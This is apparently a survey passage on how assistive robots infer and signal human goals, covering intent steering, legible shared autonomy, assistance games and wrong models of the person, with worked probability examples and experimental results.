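In a cooking experiment, a simulated person and a robot took turns to make one of 30 meals, many of which shared steps. The robot tended to do general jobs such as fetching water, which left the person with the steps that distinguish one meal from another. A meal took 18.7 steps on average without mistakes. The new method added 0.7 steps, compared with 7.0 for a robot that maximised the change in its own probabilities, 9.5 for a version that ignored past actions, and 11.0 for a method that inferred the goal without steering the person.

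The competitive experiment was a game of hide-and-seek in which the robot had to work out which of six to eight routes the hider was following. The robot showed itself to make the hider flee, then moved out of sight. The hider then resumed its route at a decision point where its next move revealed the route. The robot caught the hider sooner with this strategy than with random exploration or simple pursuit in all four simulated environments. With real robots, the strategy took 27 moves on average, 39 fewer than random exploration and 24 fewer than pursuit.

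These results show that steering works when the robot has the right policies. The simulated people followed policies from the robot's collection, and a researcher played the person in the physical tests. The method also assumes people make no mistakes and keep the same goal. In hide-and-seek, the hider never bluffed, although an opponent who understood what the seeker was doing would have good reason to.

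### Acting and speaking to be understood

A person who wants a robot's help has a reason to make their goal clear because, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out, informative behaviour makes the robot more helpful. The clearest action may not be the most efficient one. In an example from *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023), an animated baby wants a cupcake, but there is also candy nearby. Moving south is efficient but suggests that the baby wants the candy, so an animator who wants the audience to understand should have the baby go west. The same method can also mislead the audience, and the paper uses it to generate a character that seems helpful until it traps the other character.

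Suppose the person steering the arm knows that the robot is watching, and multiplies each input's usual probability by the posterior that input would give their goal. For someone who wants the cup, the weights are 0.6 × 0.86 for left, 0.3 × 0.5 for straight and 0.1 × 0.14 for right, which rescale to probabilities of 0.76, 0.22 and 0.02. One "left" from this person gives odds of 36 to 1 for the cup, or a posterior of 0.97. A machine that uses the usual probabilities is underconfident, because it computes a posterior of only 0.86.

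These probabilities are almost the same as those of an exact operator with β = 2, so a higher β would be enough to describe the behaviour here. In other cases, no positive β describes it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking game in which the person waits instead of picking an ingredient, because picking one would be more likely to confuse the robot. Waiting only wastes time for someone working alone, so a plain policy would treat it as noise, but a partner that expects signals can learn from it.

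Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that ignoring signals can put a ceiling on confidence. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the wide shape must put a block at the side, while someone working alone on the tall shape could start with either block. A block at the side is therefore at most twice as probable for the wide shape, and if that shape's prior is p, its posterior can't exceed

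2p / (1 + p)

With p = 0.2 this is one third, no matter how exact the person is. The robot still predicts the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the person starts with the top block instead, the robot adds one at the side. Both openings produce the tall shape, so the person cannot get the wide one.

The proposed robot also assumes that the person considers how it will interpret their actions. Someone who wants the tall shape does better to place the top block, because the robot then can't mistake their goal. If the person is perfectly exact, a block at the side therefore gives the wide shape a posterior of 1. Signaling the wide shape this way takes no extra work, because the block belongs there anyway. But someone who wants the tall shape may only slightly prefer the top block, so a block at the side is weaker evidence when the person is less exact. With p = 0.2 and the paper's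 settings, its formulas give the wide shape a posterior of 0.71 after a block at the side if the person has β = 5, and only 0.31 if β = 1.

People can also say what they want, often incompletely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' system assumes that the person has a plan for both partners and may mention a few of its steps. A language model estimates the probability of the person's words given those steps, and the system multiplies this by the probabilities of the person's actions. Suppose the person says "take it by the handle" after one "left", and these words are four times as probable if the person wants the cup. The odds rise from 6 to 24, and the posterior from 0.86 to 0.96.

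The system was tested on 30 puzzles in which a person needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 household tasks. The table shows the average probability it assigned to the person's true goal.

| Evidence | Puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| both | 0.74 | 0.63 |

On the puzzles, the system's inferences correlated at 0.93 with the average judgements of 100 people. The system then chose the help with the lowest expected cost. When the person asked for a red door and there were two, it opened the one that led to both likely gems. The test doesn't cover the feedback between help and evidence, because the system stopped updating its probabilities once it began to help.

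### Showing the person what the machine has inferred

A person can correct a wrong inference sooner if they can see it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, make the robot's movement show which goal it has inferred. They score each possible movement by how strongly it would suggest that goal if a person had made it:

clarity = ln π(a | s, inferred goal) − ln π(a | s, closest rival)

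where the closest rival is the other goal under which the movement is most probable. If the robot has inferred the cup, moving left scores ln 6, or 1.79, and moving straight scores zero. The robot picks the movement with the best combination of clarity and progress.

Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two targets in nearly the same direction. Halfway through each attempt, the simulation paused and they said which target they thought the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, hardly better than guessing, and 96% of the time with clearer movements, though some found the clearest setting too assertive. Fifteen others used a real robot arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Clearer movements reduced their effort on the controls by 27% but lengthened the task from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

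The reduced effort makes inference harder, because a person who has stopped steering provides no more evidence about their goal. This robot takes full control when the person lets go. That works well if they let go because the robot has inferred their goal correctly, but they might also let go out of confusion. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot was confident and wrong, and they warn that its assertive movements could then be harder to ignore.

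### Planning without a confidence threshold

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) combine reacting, learning and signalling in one model, now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same world and share a reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine starts with a prior over possible reward functions and learns from the person's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person does not do best by acting as they would alone. They also show that finding the best joint behaviour amounts to solving a POMDP, a decision problem with hidden information, which in this case is the reward function. Ramírez and Geffner used the same kind of problem for goal recognition.

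As in hindsight optimisation, averaging over the posterior takes confidence into account, so the designer doesn't have to choose a threshold for helping. A full solution also includes the value of what the machine can learn later, so the best action can be to wait or to move the arm to a more informative position.

The exact calculation is infeasible for most real problems. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work handled fewer than 20 possible goals, while their Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In the game, the assistant has to help a person build a house without seeing the design. A neural network reads the history of actions and predicts the type of block that belongs at each location and the person's next action. A search program uses these predictions to simulate what might happen after each action the assistant could take.

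A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so if the assistant is right with probability p, placing a block has an expected immediate reward of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive when p is above one half. The reward determines this cut-off, which can shift when the search includes later consequences.

In simulation, the modelled person needed 245 actions to build alone and 179 with this assistant, which did about a quarter of the building. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only four actions. Real participants also needed fewer actions with the new assistant than alone, and they rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. When the new assistant had built walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

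The assistant predicts each block separately, so it doesn't need a closed list of complete houses. But it learned from a collection of house designs, and the reward assumes that the person wants some fixed arrangement of blocks. The game can't represent the goal of someone who only wants to explore.

### When the model of the person is wrong

An assistance game needs a model of how the person acts, and a plan based on the wrong model can be worse than a simple one. In the block example, suppose 20% of people want the wide shape and nobody knows about the signal, so those who want the tall shape start at the side half of the time. The robot that expects signals mistakes each of these side starts for a request for the wide shape. It succeeds with everyone who wants the wide shape and half of those who want the tall one, or 60% of people. The robot that expects no signals always builds the tall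 shape and succeeds with 80%.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, whether or not the model is accurate, a robot that expects signals responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. In the example, everyone could get the right shape once they knew what each placement meant, whereas the other robot would keep failing the same 20%. This is a good argument for an assistant that someone uses every day, but a weaker one for an assistant that strangers use once. Their paper tests the method only in calculations, so it is unclear how quickly people would learn the signals.

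Another reply is to choose the model of the person by comparing it with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of Minecraft players. The two that only maximised reward predicted real actions badly and built much faster than people. Pure imitation predicted actions best but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Models that combined imitation with planning predicted actions almost as well as pure imitation and built at about the human pace. Assistants trained with these combined models also generally did best when paired with the other models, which is some evidence that they don't depend on one exact description of the person.

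The partners could also adapt to each other over many rounds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give efficient algorithms that let a person and an assistant approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint policy. They prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable in general. The average shortfall from the 63% shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning methods, but the guarantee requires the person to follow a particular algorithm, which real people may not do.
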